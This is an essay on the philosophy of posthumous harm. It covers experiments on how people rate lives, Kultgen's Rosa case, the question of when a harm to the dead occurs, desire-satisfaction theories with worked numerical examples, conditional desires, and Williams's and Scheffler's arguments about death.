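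Four of the stories concerned events after death. Alex discovers a drug for a painful disease at 35 and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. In a longer version, people find out after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects, and his work is discredited. Jose, a political activist, goes to prison as a traitor at 35 and stays there in terrible conditions until he dies at 75. In the longer version, his country later recognises him as a hero and martyr. Every student rated both versions of both lives, mixed in with the other stories.

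Learning of the posthumous event shifted all six ratings in the expected direction, and every shift was statistically significant. Readers rated Alex's life as worse, less happy and more unhappy when they learned of the birth defects, and Jose's as better and happier when they learned that his country had honoured him. Ratings of happiness and unhappiness shifted about half as much as ratings of how good the life was.

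Alex was just as happy in both versions, since he was dead when the bad news came out. If the news still lowered the students' estimate of his happiness, the same mistake may have lowered their estimate of how good his life was. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the ending may have affected how the students saw the whole story, or that the students had trouble ignoring something they knew and Alex didn't. The second explanation is very close to Partridge's. But the news lowered their estimate of how good his life was by more than their estimate of his happiness, so they may also really believe that later events matter.

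The students also showed little sign of holding a settled view. Those who changed Alex's rating most did not tend to change Jose's most, although someone who consistently thinks that posthumous events count should lower the first and raise the second. More religious students did not change their ratings significantly more than others, but nobody asked the students whether they believed in an afterlife.

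The experiment is less relevant to posthumous harm because the later events in Alex's and Jose's cases mostly revealed what had been true all along, as the evidence did in Grover's story about the murderer. Alex's drug was presumably harming babies while the world was praising him, and Jose was presumably a far-sighted thinker while he was in prison. The institution built by Feinberg's founder, however, was healthy when he died. A better test would ask people to rate a life whose work really succeeded and then failed for reasons unrelated to its quality, perhaps because a war destroyed it.

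The students may also have rated the stories rather than the lives. Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, had already found that people give great weight to how a life ends, rating a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. A posthumous scandal might simply give the story a new ending. To test whether engaging plots explained their results, Rozin and Stellar asked 38 other students how engaging each story was. Jose's story, with its posthumous vindication, scored highest, at 73.3, and the story of an ordinary family man who fishes in his spare time scored lowest, at 21.9. Yet as a life, Jose's scored only 41.1, the second lowest, while the family man's scored 67.2, the second highest. So more engaging stories were not generally rated as better lives, though this does not rule out a preference for happy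 endings.

Jose's score was still low. The students thought his vindication improved his life but came nowhere near making up for forty years in prison.

### Rosa and the cult

Ben Bramble makes a similar argument about Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson. If posthumous success benefits people, their enormous fame should mean their lives were not so unfortunate after all, which he thinks is plainly false. Kultgen notes that a defender could reply that van Gogh and Dickinson mostly wanted success while they were alive. Kultgen's own case avoids this reply by stipulating what the person wanted.

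Rosa dies at a hundred, having achieved all her goals and enjoyed nearly everything. She has only one, weak desire about what happens after her death, which is that people say only good things whenever they speak of her. Her neighbours come to believe that she was the Antichrist and start a cult whose daily rituals consist of speaking ill of her. Everyone else forgets her. The cult lasts for thousands of years.

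If each insult frustrates Rosa's desire a little, the harms add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her life was worth 1,000 to her and each insult subtracts 0.1. At one insult a day, the total falls to 1,000 − 10,000 × 0.1 = 0 after about 27 years, and any further insult means that Rosa has had a life not worth living. Kultgen considers this absurd and concludes that we should stop trusting the judgement that unfelt events harm the dead.

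Kultgen devotes most of his paper to rebutting possible replies. One is that Rosa's desire can be frustrated only once. He responds by describing Michael, whose partner once kissed someone else, and Dwight, whose partner had a long secret affair. Both men wanted fidelity equally, and neither ever finds out. If unfelt infidelity harms anyone, it surely harmed Dwight more than Michael.

Defenders might instead say that no amount of posthumous harm can outweigh what happens during a life. But then the slightest felt discomfort would be worse for Rosa than any posthumous wrong, and posthumous harm would hardly be worth caring about. They might also say that each insult matters less than the one before. Kultgen doubts this, using the example of a travelling salesman whom an old schoolmate secretly slanders in town after town for thirty years. If the first slander harms the salesman, it is hard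 to see why an identical hundredth should harm him less.

Defenders could accept the conclusion. Kultgen thinks they would then have to agree that if Rosa learned at thirty what the cult would do, and could prevent it by dying that day, she could reasonably choose to do so and give up seventy excellent years. Hardly anyone would call that choice reasonable.

Rosa's case is a problem for a theory that counts each frustration of a desire separately and adds them up, but the problem arises for the living as well as the dead. A living woman might have a wonderful life while millions of strangers insult her every day on a website in a language she cannot read, with no effect on her. If she has Rosa's weak desire for a good name, adding up the insults implies that her life is not worth living, even while she is enjoying it. So anyone persuaded by Rosa's case should also doubt that unfelt events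 can harm the living, or else doubt that frustrations should be added up this way.

The second option is attractive because another version of the desire theory compares whole lives by which one the person would most want to lead. Rosa would without hesitation choose a hundred splendid years followed by the cult over thirty splendid years without it. Her life was therefore well worth living, although it would have been slightly better without the cult. Boonin proposes weighing felt and unfelt harms by how much the person wants to avoid each, and this gives the same answer if we apply it to the cult as a whole. Kultgen applies it to each insult separately and so finds it compatible with his unwelcome result.

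On the whole-life version, the size of a posthumous harm depends on what the person would have given up to prevent it. Rosa would have given up very little. The founder might have given up several comfortable years to keep his institution running after his death. If so, its collapse in Case B was a serious loss for him, provided the theory counts events after his death as part of the life he was choosing.

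## When a posthumous harm happens: Pitcher's second-to-last president

If a collapse after the founder's death harms him as he was while alive, the harm seems to come before its cause. George Pitcher, who proposed this view, gave an example in May 1983. If the world blows up under the president who follows Ronald Reagan, the explosion makes it true, even during Reagan's own term, that he is the second-to-last president of the United States.

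### What the explosion does to Reagan

An explosion that destroyed the world during the next presidency would change nothing in the White House of 1983. But the statement "Reagan is the second-to-last president" is also about who comes after him, so its truth depends partly on the future. The world survived George H.W. Bush's presidency, so anyone who made the statement in 1983 was already wrong, though nobody could have known it.

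Heathwood gives the more ordinary example of Mia, who announces that the cigarette she is smoking is her last but smokes another five years later. Her announcement was false all along, like the founder's deathbed belief about his institution. Feinberg took the same view of harm. He held that it was true all along that the dead person's interest would fail, and that the later event only reveals this to the rest of us.

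Some people deny that statements about an undecided future are true or false in advance. On their view, Mia's announcement becomes false only when she lights the second cigarette. A dead person's desire would likewise become frustrated only when the unwanted event happened. Heathwood thinks that this view may have serious problems, but that backward causation is not one of them.

The president example does not establish harm by itself, because being second-to-last is not bad for a president. It shows that later events can settle facts about an earlier life, but Pitcher needed a separate argument that any of those facts make the life worse. *I Owe It To Her* (Franchitti 2026) explains that Pitcher blamed the worry about backward causation on a picture of harm as "a kind of alteration in one's metaphysical state", meaning a change in the victim's own condition, like a bruise. Philosophy Now's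 *Are There Duties To The Dead* illustrates his point with a daughter who dies in India without her parent's knowledge. The parent has suffered a terrible loss, but nothing in the parent's body or mind has changed.

Walter Glannon keeps the view of harm that Pitcher rejects. *The vulnerability of the dead* (Scarre, 2013) reports his objection, similar to Belshaw's, that a logical link between my interests and a later event changes nothing in my body or mind. On that view, the daughter's death does not harm the parent until it affects them. People who find that hard to believe have a reason to side with Pitcher, but it comes from the example of the daughter, not that of the president.

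### Five answers to "when?"

Suppose Ann founds a nature reserve at 40. From then until she dies at 70, she wants it to last at least a century. Twenty years after her death, a water company drains it.

Many people assume that the draining can harm Ann only if it harms her at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death points out that this could mean either that there is a time when it is true that the draining was bad for her, or that there is a time when she is worse off than she would have been without it. If you stub your toe on Monday and it throbs until Tuesday, it is still true on Friday that stubbing it was bad for you, but you are no longer worse off.

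This distinction explains both the appeal and the weakness of saying that Ann is *always* worse off, a view some philosophers attribute to Fred Feldman. If the draining was bad for her, it may be true at all times that it was bad for her. But it is absurd to say that she was suffering the loss before she was born.

It seems more natural to say that she is worse off *after the event*. Neil Feit and Ben Bradley defend this kind of answer about death itself, arguing that a person's death is bad for them at the times when they would otherwise have been living well. Their reasoning doesn't carry over easily to Ann, because she would have been dead when the company arrived whether or not it drained the reserve. Harriet Baber does allow that people who no longer exist can be harmed. The obvious objection is that a shoe isn't badly off for lacking friendship and pleasure, because it cannot have them,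 and neither can Ann after her death. Some philosophers reply that people in the past are as real as people in the present, much as people in Peru are as real as people in Norway. That may help us refer to Ann after she has died, but it does not make her able to gain or lose anything then.

Julian Lamont thinks the loss happens when an event ensures that we will not get a good we could otherwise have had. This gives the harm a precise date, though by that date Ann no longer exists to suffer it. Oddly, the date can also depend on whether a contract could have been cancelled. If the company signed a contract when Ann was 65 to drain the reserve, and nobody could have cancelled it, the signature ensured the loss and so harmed her at 65. If somebody could have cancelled it, the loss did not happen until the water ran out.

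Pitcher answers that Ann is worse off *while she has the desire*. Feinberg agreed and dated the harm from the moment a person acquires the interest, so Ann's loss begins when she is 40. Kant seems to have held a similar view about reputation, since he wrote that someone who repeats a slander about him in a hundred years injures him now. This view implies that people can be doing well or badly in ways that seem to make no difference to them at the time.

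Scarre's example is a painter called Vin Gough, who resembles Bramble's van Gogh except that he craves the approval of critics, which comes only after he has died in misery. On Pitcher's view, the painter's ambition was succeeding throughout his misery in the garret, and Scarre admits it sounds strained to say this raised his well-being. The philosopher Owen King adds that if present well-being depends on future events, researchers who try to measure it are making a mistake. On that view, nobody could work out how well Ann was doing at 60 without knowing what would happen to the reserve decades later.

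Scarre nevertheless defends Pitcher, using King Priam of Troy. Suppose Priam had died content while the Greek fleet was still at sea. His city and his children would still have perished, and most of us would still think of him as a tragic figure. Scarre suggests that in Priam's case we think about how long his achievements lasted, and in the painter's case about how wretched he felt. If the painter had been confident in his work and painted for posterity, his later fame would seem good for him. This explains why the two cases strike us differently, but Priam's case is better evidence about his life as a whole than about any particular day of it. Few people who pity Priam would say that he was badly off on a pleasant day ten years before the war.

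The remaining answer is that Ann's loss happens at no particular time. Nagel thought we can locate a person exactly in space and time, but not everything good or bad that happens to them. William Grey takes this to mean that the time of the harm is vague, like the onset of baldness. But a vague period still has to come before, during or after the event, so his reading is not a separate answer. The bolder reading is that the draining makes Ann's life worse without making her worse off at any time.

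Heathwood objects that some harms have dates, since a headache is plainly bad for a person while it hurts. A philosopher could say that only harms after death lack a date, but Heathwood calls this dubiously ad hoc.

### Whether a desire has to overlap with its object

Desire theorists face the same question about living people. Heathwood argued in 2005 for a concurrence requirement, which says that getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it. R.M. Hare expressed the idea by counting only "now-for-now" and "then-for-then" preferences. By the time the company drains the reserve, Ann no longer has any desires, so on this view draining it doesn't harm her.

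The requirement is attractive because people's desires change. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who longs to live in Japan at 21 but then loses all interest, and whose employer posts him there when he is 30. It is hard to see what he has gained. Ann's case differs slightly because she never changed her mind.

But the requirement seems too strict if it covers desires about the past. In Heathwood's example, Fabienne has recently become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won, but they lost. If this is slightly bad for her, it must be bad for her now, while she has the desire, because she didn't care about baseball in 2018. That counts against Baber's view that the benefit or harm occurs at the time of the thing desired.

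Dale Dorsey and Donald Bruckner place the benefit or harm at the time of the desire, even when its object lies in the future. For Ann, that is between the ages of 40 and 70. Eden Lin has proposed that it comes at the time of the desire or the time of its object, whichever is later. That gives the right result for Fabienne, but it places Ann's loss at the draining, when she is dead. Lin also offers a version that requires the person to exist at that time, on which the draining does not harm her. Duncan Purves suggests that the harm occupies both times together, as a class can meet on Mondays and Fridays. Ann's loss would then occupy the thirty years in which she wanted the reserve to last and also the day of the draining, when she no longer exists.

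Choo defends a position between Heathwood's and Dorsey's, on which desires about the past count, but desires about the future count only if the person still has them when the time comes. His example is Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty.

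His argument also uses two principles, which he takes from Dorsey and Lin. Roughly, something can be good or bad for you at a time only if:

1. You care about it at that time.
2. Everything that the benefit or harm depends on is in place by then.

Helen's case satisfies both, because at fifty she cares about the singing and the singing has happened. Ann's case never seems to satisfy both at once. While she cares about the reserve, the company has not yet drained it, and by the time it has, she no longer cares about anything.

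A defender of posthumous harm can use Pitcher's president to reply that Ann's loss may depend on its being true that the reserve will not last, rather than on the draining having happened. If that was true all along, everything her loss requires was in place on the day she founded the reserve, and both principles are satisfied from 40 to 70. But this reply requires the future to be settled in advance. Steven Luper, who himself believes that events after death can harm us, raises the further objection that people do not usually think they have got what they wanted until it has happened. If a reliable prophet had told Ann at 60 that the reserve would last, she would have been delighted, but she would probably have said that she was going to get her wish, not that she already had it.

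### Ann's loss in numbers

Suppose Ann's desire has a strength of 8. On the summing version of the desire theory, the desire is worth +8 to her if the reserve lasts the century and −8 if it doesn't. By the comparativist formula, the draining is worth −8 − 8 = −16 to her.

This ignores how long she had the desire, and Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether that matters. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that it does. If only strength at the moment of fulfilment counted, satisfying a sudden urge to shout at another driver could be better for you than finishing a book you had moderately wanted to write for years. He proposes counting both a desire's average strength and its duration, which is simplest to do by multiplying them. Ann's desire had strength 8 for 30 years, giving 8 × 30 = 240, so the draining is worth −240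 − 240 = −480.

The average allows for changes in strength. If Ann's desire had a strength of 10 until she was 60 and only 4 in her last ten years, when she was tired and ill, the average would still be (10 × 20 + 4 × 10) ÷ 30 = 8.

| When Ann is worse off | Date of the loss | Loss, ignoring duration | Loss, counting duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | All times, even before her birth | 16 | 480 |
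| After the event | From the draining onwards | 16 | 480 |
| At the event (Lamont) | The day of the draining | 16 | 480 |
| While she has the desire (Pitcher, Dorsey, Bruckner) | Ages 40 to 70 | 16 | 480 |
| At both times together (Purves) | Ages 40 to 70 and the day of the draining | 16 | 480 |
| At no particular time | None | 16 | 480 |
| Only if desire and object overlap | None, because there is no loss | 0 | 0 |
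| At the later time, if she exists then (Lin's stricter version) | None, because there is no loss | 0 | 0 |

All the answers that allow a loss give it the same size, but they date it differently. Those that date it to the draining have to explain why the loss is 8 when Ann's desire has zero strength on that day. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* raises a related objection, that Lin's view gives implausible answers about how much a satisfied desire benefits someone.

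Pitcher's answer works better if duration counts. If it doesn't, and we spread the loss evenly, a loss of 16 over 30 years is about 0.53 a year. If Ann had founded the reserve at 55, the same loss would fall within 15 years, at about 1.07 a year. Having the desire for half as long would then double her yearly loss, which is absurd. If duration counts, she loses 16 a year in both cases.

However, counting duration has an awkward result for parents who die young. Suppose Ruth also wanted Sam to flourish, with strength 8, for the six years between his birth and her death. If his life had gone badly, she would have lost 2 × 8 × 6 = 96, a fifth of what Ann lost. Hardly anyone would accept that Ruth had so much less at stake just because she died sooner. Mariqueo-Russell's proposal doesn't require multiplication, so a theorist could give duration less weight. But any weight at all makes Ruth's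 stake smaller than that of a mother who wanted the same thing just as much for forty years.

The twenty years between Ann's death and the draining don't affect any of these figures, and the loss would be the same if the company had waited until the day before the century was up. Many people expect a posthumous loss to be smaller the longer after death it comes. Scarre thinks it often is, because people usually care less about the distant future. Priam would probably have minded less about the fall of Troy if it had come a hundred years after his death. But a poet who wants immortal fame might care more about being read in two thousand years than in two hundred.

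### Whether the harm needs a date

A desire theorist who claims that the draining harmed Ann has to reject the concurrence requirement, at least for people who still have the desire when they die. The theorist then has three options. Dating the loss to the years when Ann had the desire keeps the existence requirement, but implies that she was badly off during years that may have been happy. Dating it to the draining or later means giving up the existence requirement. The third option is to say that the loss has no date.

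The third option has the fewest problems for a comparativist, who already needs it to account for death. The Stanford entry contrasts death with a coma. A week in a coma makes your life worse by making that week worse. Death can make your life worse by depriving you of good years, even if there is no period in which you are worse off. If a comparativist can say this about death, it is not ad hoc to say it about the draining of Ann's reserve. The option also allows for headaches, which make a life worse by making an hour of it worse. The comparativist still has to show that a frustrated desire counts towards the value of Ann's life, but dating the harm would not show that.

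The view that posthumous harm has no date also helps those who believe in such harm but reject the desire theory. Suppose people ridicule a man after his death, and ridicule is bad for people whether or not they mind it. If he never cared what others thought of him, we cannot date the harm to a time when he cared.

The date of a harm might still matter to someone deciding what to do. Heathwood raises this problem using one of Parfit's cases, in which a patient wakes up in hospital unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Nearly everyone in his place would hope he had already had the ten hours, because they would be over. If we can disregard past harms in this way, and Ann's loss lies entirely between 40 and 70, the water company could admit that draining the reserve harms her and still give the harm no weight.

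Heathwood mentions several replies. A preference for past over future pain may not extend to harms that nobody feels, and a past harm might matter less without ceasing to matter. It is also doubtful that other people should share the patient's preference. His daughter, hearing the news in another country, might reasonably hope that he had suffered for one hour rather than ten, whichever day it happened. The company's directors are in her position, since the harm they are considering is someone else's.

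## Williams's Elina Makropulos and desires that depend on staying alive

Ann died still wanting her reserve to last, and a desire theorist can say that the water company frustrated that desire twenty years later. But she presumably also wanted supper on the evening she died, and nobody would say that her family let her down by not cooking it. Anyone who thinks that well-being depends on desires has to explain why only some desires can still be satisfied or frustrated after death. The usual explanation starts from Bernard Williams's essay about Elina Makropulos, a woman who lived too long.

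"The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Her father, a court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her, and it has kept her at 42 for 300 years. She is healthy and a famous singer, but everything bores her and she has grown cold towards other people. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula. Williams thought Elina had run out of the kind of desire that gives a person a reason to go on living, and that anyone who lived long enough would do the same.

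### What death does to a desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death illustrates Williams's idea with a woman who wants to die but may still want food and clothes for as long as she has to live. Williams called desires like these conditional, because she has them only on the assumption that she will be alive, so they cannot help her decide whether to stay alive. A categorical desire does not depend on that assumption and can give a person a reason to live. The entry's example is a father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life. He wants this whether or not he survives, and it gives him a reason to survive, because he can then look after her.

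Williams used categorical desires to answer Epicurus. If you want something, you have a reason to avoid whatever would stop you from getting it. Death would stop you from getting many of the things you want categorically, so you have a reason to avoid it, even if being dead is painless.

His definition covers two desires that a parent would rarely think of separating. The father might want to bring his daughter up himself, or he might want her to have a good start whoever provides it. The wish for her good start gives him a reason to stay alive only while she needs him. If his sister would bring her up just as well, he could die without putting it at risk. So his death affects his desires in different ways:

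- It cancels his desire to be well fed, which he had only on the assumption that he would be alive.
- It frustrates his desire to bring his daughter up himself.
- It leaves open his desire that she thrive, which later events can still satisfy or frustrate.

Once a father has died without bringing up his daughter, nothing that happens later can change that fact. Posthumous benefit and harm are possible only through desires like his wish that she thrive.

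### The rule for conditional desires

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley worked out a general account in their paper "Desires" (2008), which the philosopher Richard Chappell explains in a blog post, *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008). They treat a desire as a relation between a person and two propositions, the object of the desire (P) and its condition (Q). A desire for P on condition Q is:

- satisfied if P and Q are both true;
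- frustrated if Q is true and P is false;
- cancelled if Q is false, whether or not P is true.

An unconditional desire can be treated as a conditional one whose condition is bound to be true, so nothing can cancel it. McDaniel and Bradley compare conditional desires to conditional bets. If you bet that a horse will win provided the ground is dry, and it rains, the bet is off and you neither win nor lose. Chappell gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa doesn't exist, but it would be odd to say that her desire has been thwarted.

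Satisfaction and frustration alone are not enough to describe desires that depend on staying alive. Suppose the woman who wants to die also wants supper tomorrow if she is still alive. If she wants the statement "if I am alive tomorrow, I have supper" to be true, dying tonight would satisfy her desire, because logicians usually count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. If she wants to be alive tomorrow and have supper, dying tonight would frustrate her desire, and she would turn out to want to live after all.

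The table applies the rule to five of Ruth's wishes, assuming that she dies when Sam is six and that he does well.

| What Ruth wants | Condition | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good supper tomorrow | She is alive tomorrow | She dies tonight | Cancelled |
| A trip to Lisbon next spring, if she still feels like it | She still wants to go | By spring she is dead and wants nothing | Cancelled |
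| To bring Sam up herself | None | She dies when he is six | Frustrated |
| That Sam thrive | None | He is happy and healthy at thirty | Satisfied |
| That her brother take Sam in if she dies | She dies | Her brother takes him in | Satisfied |

Ruth's wish about her brother, in the last row, is conditional on her death. If she had recovered, the wish would have been cancelled, and nobody would have thought she had lost anything. Much of what people write in their wills is conditional in the same way.

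### Telling a condition from part of the object

The rule does not specify which desires are conditional, and they are easy to misidentify. Chappell recalls someone in a class suggesting that a person might want tea on condition that there is sugar. He thinks it more plausible that this person wants tea with sugar, so a lack of sugar thwarts the desire. His test is whether going without is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. By this test, death frustrates Ruth's wish to bring Sam up. She would be sorry to learn that she would not do it, and would take little comfort from hearing that the question no longer arose.

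Another mistake is to think a desire has been cancelled when something more important has outweighed it. McDaniel and Bradley wrote that an ordinary desire, such as the desire for Bob to be happy, is conditional on Bob's happiness not having terrible consequences, like a billion deaths. Chappell objected that in such a case he would still want Bob to be happy but would want even more to avoid the deaths. He would be sorry about Bob, but he would not be sorry to miss an ice cream he no longer felt like eating. Bradley replied in a comment that the outweighing story "seems better there". Likewise, a dying patient may be in so much pain that she welcomes death. Her wish to bring up her child is outweighed but not cancelled, so her death still frustrates it.

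It is also unclear how a conditional desire differs from a mere preference. According to McDaniel and Bradley, if you want chocolate on condition that you crave it, you prefer craving it and eating it to craving it and going without. But you could have that preference without wanting chocolate. Bradley suggested that a desire is "warmer" and has more pull, like an urge. Chappell wondered whether the difference is that someone with a conditional desire would rather have it satisfied than cancelled. The woman who wants to die seems to be a counterexample, since she wants food if she is alive but would rather be dead. Chappell could reply that the woman only prefers being fed to being hungry, but this is hard to believe if she is hungry enough.

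Often there may be no fact about whether a person attached a condition to a wish. In his post *theorizing about desire* (2008), Chappell discusses Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that many children who want to be firemen when they grow up want this unconditionally, but have not thought it through and take for granted that they will still want it as adults. Chappell prefers to treat the desire as conditional, because that explains why a contented accountant is no worse off for having wanted, at five, to be a fireman. We can ask the accountant what he meant, or at least what he thinks now, but we can't ask a dead woman who said she wanted her roses kept up. She may have meant for her own pleasure, for the neighbours', or for as long as it was no trouble, and it may never have occurred to her to choose.

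### Desires that people no longer have

Ruth's wish to see Lisbon is what Parfit described as a desire that is implicitly conditional on its own persistence. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives his example of wanting to play cards. Once you stop wanting to play, you no longer have a reason to.

A desire that is conditional on its own persistence differs from one that is conditional on the person's being alive. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) says that he now wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy. His wish does not depend on his continuing to have it, though it presumably does depend on his being alive. He also distinguishes two people who want to marry. One wants to be married only if he will still like the idea once he is married, while the other thinks matrimony is sacred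 and wants to be married whether or not he will like it. Bykvist holds that desires based on ideals are characteristically unconditional in this second way.

But people sometimes give up their ideals, and Parfit thought that they could then reasonably ignore the desires based on them. Suppose Ann had decided at sixty that her reserve was keeping poor farmers off good land, and had spent her last ten years campaigning to have it drained. Few people would say the water company had wronged or harmed her by draining it. Under the rule, nothing has cancelled her earlier wish, because it was unconditional, but we disregard it because she later rejected it.

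Some philosophers have tried to extend this to everyone who dies. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes what it calls the immunity argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It makes no difference to people's well-being whether they get what they used to want but no longer do.
2. The dead no longer want anything.
3. So nothing that happens after people die makes any difference to their well-being.

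Mark Vorobej and David Suits have defended arguments of this kind, holding that we have no reason to care whether events fulfil our desires once those desires are gone. Steven Luper, who writes the encyclopedia entry, linked the argument to Parfit's view of past desires in 2006. In the 2026 version, he instead cites Parfit against it, on the ground that only some desires depend on their own persistence.

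The distinction weakens the first premise. Suppose we had asked Ruth, "If an illness made you forget Sam, would you still want someone to feed him?" She would have thought the answer was obviously yes. A parent's wish for a child to be cared for doesn't depend on the parent's own future the way a wish to play cards does.

Luper's own reply is that a desire stops counting when we abandon it voluntarily, and that merely being past is not enough. We take up most of our aims expecting to revise them, so when we drop one for something more important, we use the same judgement that led us to adopt it. Roughly, he counts a change as voluntary unless we oppose it or would oppose it. Taking a pill to lose the desire to smoke is voluntary. But if the water company had kidnapped Ann, brainwashed her into not caring about wildlife, and then drained her reserve, it could hardly defend itself by pointing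 out that she no longer minded.

Luper's rule is not enough on its own when tastes change unnoticed. A punk fan of twenty may be horrified at the thought of losing interest in punk, yet have lost it by fifty. Under Luper's rule the change was involuntary, so his old desire still counts and he loses something by missing a concert he would now hate. The sensible answer is that he wanted to go to concerts only if he would enjoy them, whatever he said at twenty. So we need Parfit's condition as well as Luper's, and if a desire meets both, the fact that it is past does not seem to be a reason to ignore it.

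Ruth's desire that Sam thrive passes both tests, since death did not change her mind and she would have opposed losing her concern for him as strongly as anything. In this respect dying is much more like brainwashing than like growing out of punk. Unlike Ruth, the brainwashed Ann still exists to suffer a loss, but that difference concerns existence, not past desires. Someone who still accepts the first premise has to rely on the requirement that a desire and its object overlap in time, which the timing of Ann's loss has already brought into question.

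### Wanting things only if one survives

If death can frustrate only some desires, perhaps we could protect ourselves by having no such desires. Luper calls this thanatizing our desires. Someone who wants a project to succeed would try to want only that it succeed if she lives. Death would then cancel her wish, and she would have nothing to fear from it.

Luper thinks this would backfire, and the comparativist formula shows why. Suppose Ruth's desire for supper has a strength of 2, her desire to bring Sam up has a strength of 8, and a cancelled desire counts as zero. If she dies before she can bring Sam up, she loses 8 − (−8) = 16. If she dies before supper, her desire for it is cancelled rather than frustrated, but she still loses 2 − 0 = 2 because she misses a supper she would have liked. If she managed to want to bring Sam up only on condition that she was alive, her loss would still be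 8. Death would also take away all the desires she would have formed and satisfied later. To lose nothing by dying, she would have to want nothing that a longer life could give her, and Luper argues that this would be as bad for her as the harm she was trying to avoid.

This is also a reason to doubt that death is bad for people only because it frustrates their categorical desires. Timmerman rejects such views in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* and argues that death is bad because of what it deprives us of. A man with no larger projects, who lived for good suppers and sunny afternoons, would lose many of both by dying at forty.

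Luper's objection does not quite show that thanatizing is always pointless, since halving a loss can be worthwhile. A woman with months to live may be better off if she stops setting her heart on dancing at her granddaughter's wedding. But thanatizing works badly for wishes that do not require one's presence. Ann's desire for her reserve to last also had a strength of 8. If the reserve had three chances in four of lasting, and desire theorists are right to count what happens after her death, her wish was worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 to her on average. If she had wanted it to last only while she was alive, what happened to it after her death would have been worth nothing to her. Adding the condition would have helped only if the reserve was more likely to fail than to last.

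Luper adds that it is prudent to avoid projects that nobody could complete in a normal lifetime, which is good advice for someone who wants to finish the work personally. But Ann wanted her reserve to last at least a century, knowing that other people would have to look after it. Luper also believes that events after death can affect a person's interests, so it is hard to see why, on his view, the length of the project should put her off.

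People probably cannot add such conditions to their desires at will. Ruth could perhaps talk herself out of wanting to see Lisbon. But if she told us that she wanted Sam to be happy only while she was alive, we would wonder whether she loved him rather than admire her prudence.

### Whether categorical desires run out

Williams thought we should be glad to die eventually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he set two conditions for an endless life to be desirable: it should clearly be me who lives it, and my future state should be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive. If I keep my present character, I will sooner or later have done everything a person like me finds worth doing, and I will become as bored as Elina. If I replace my categorical desires whenever they wear out, I may avoid boredom, but that distant life will have so little to do with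 my present aims that I have no reason to look forward to it.

John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. Someone may climb a mountain to prove that she can, and have no wish to do it again. But people go back to good food, music, sex and prayer for as long as they live, and if they space these out, it is not obvious that they would ever tire of them. Fischer's reply requires people to want more life for the sake of such things, but Williams thought we want a good meal only given that we will be alive. Many people do seem to regard looking forward to music as a reason to live.

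Critics including Nagel and Jonathan Glover have also doubted that such lives would become dull. It is also unclear whether gradual change is as bad as Williams thought. Most people of seventy have few of the aims they had at fifteen and are not sorry to have changed. Gorman defends only part of Williams's conclusion, arguing that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

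Boredom mainly threatens desires to do or experience something. A woman may get tired of singing after three hundred years, but it is less clear that she would get tired of wanting her great-grandchildren to be safe. Williams could answer that Elina had grown cold toward people too. If he was right, someone in her position would have little to gain or lose from anything that happened after her death.

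The philosopher Samuel Scheffler raised a simpler objection. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that Williams's reasoning applies as much to a very long life as to an endless one. Elina was 342 when she gave up, and nobody has lived long enough to tell us whether her reaction was typical. Scheffler still thought that Williams had said something important about human life.

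### Thirty days after your death

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan and die peacefully, but that they know an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expected most people to be horrified and to lose interest in much of what they had been doing. Looking for a cure for cancer that would take decades to find would seem pointless, and perhaps so would writing a novel or trying to reform an institution.

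The asteroid would kill people you love, which might explain the horror. Scheffler therefore added another scenario, based on P.D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile but nobody dies early. He thought that people would still lose confidence in many of their projects. If so, those projects depend on strangers who do not exist yet. He concluded that in some ways their existence matters more to us than our own survival, because we all know that we will die and most of us carry on with our work regardless.

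A cancer researcher might want patients to be cured if there are any. If there are none left, this conditional desire is cancelled. That would explain why she stops work, but she would have no more reason to be sad than a gambler whose bet is called off. If Scheffler is right that she would be dismayed, she must also have wanted there to be people in the future, living well partly because of her work. That desire isn't conditional on her being alive or there to see it.

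Scheffler was predicting people's reactions without surveys to support him. Some people might react to the news by spending more time with their friends and enjoying it. But even if his prediction is correct, a hedonist can accept it. In both scenarios people know what is coming, so their lives get worse in ways they can feel. They are sad, their work no longer absorbs them, and they may stop getting up in the morning. All of this would also happen if the astronomers were mistaken and the asteroid missed.

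To find out whether a future that a person never experiences affects her well-being, we need a case in which she doesn't know about it. Suppose nobody has spotted the asteroid. The researcher works happily until she dies at eighty, believing that her results will save millions of lives, and thirty days later the asteroid kills everyone. Whether this makes her life worse is the same question Feinberg asked about the founder. People's reactions to a forecast cannot answer it, because she never hears one.

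## Charles Byrne's skeleton and the wishes of the dead about their bodies

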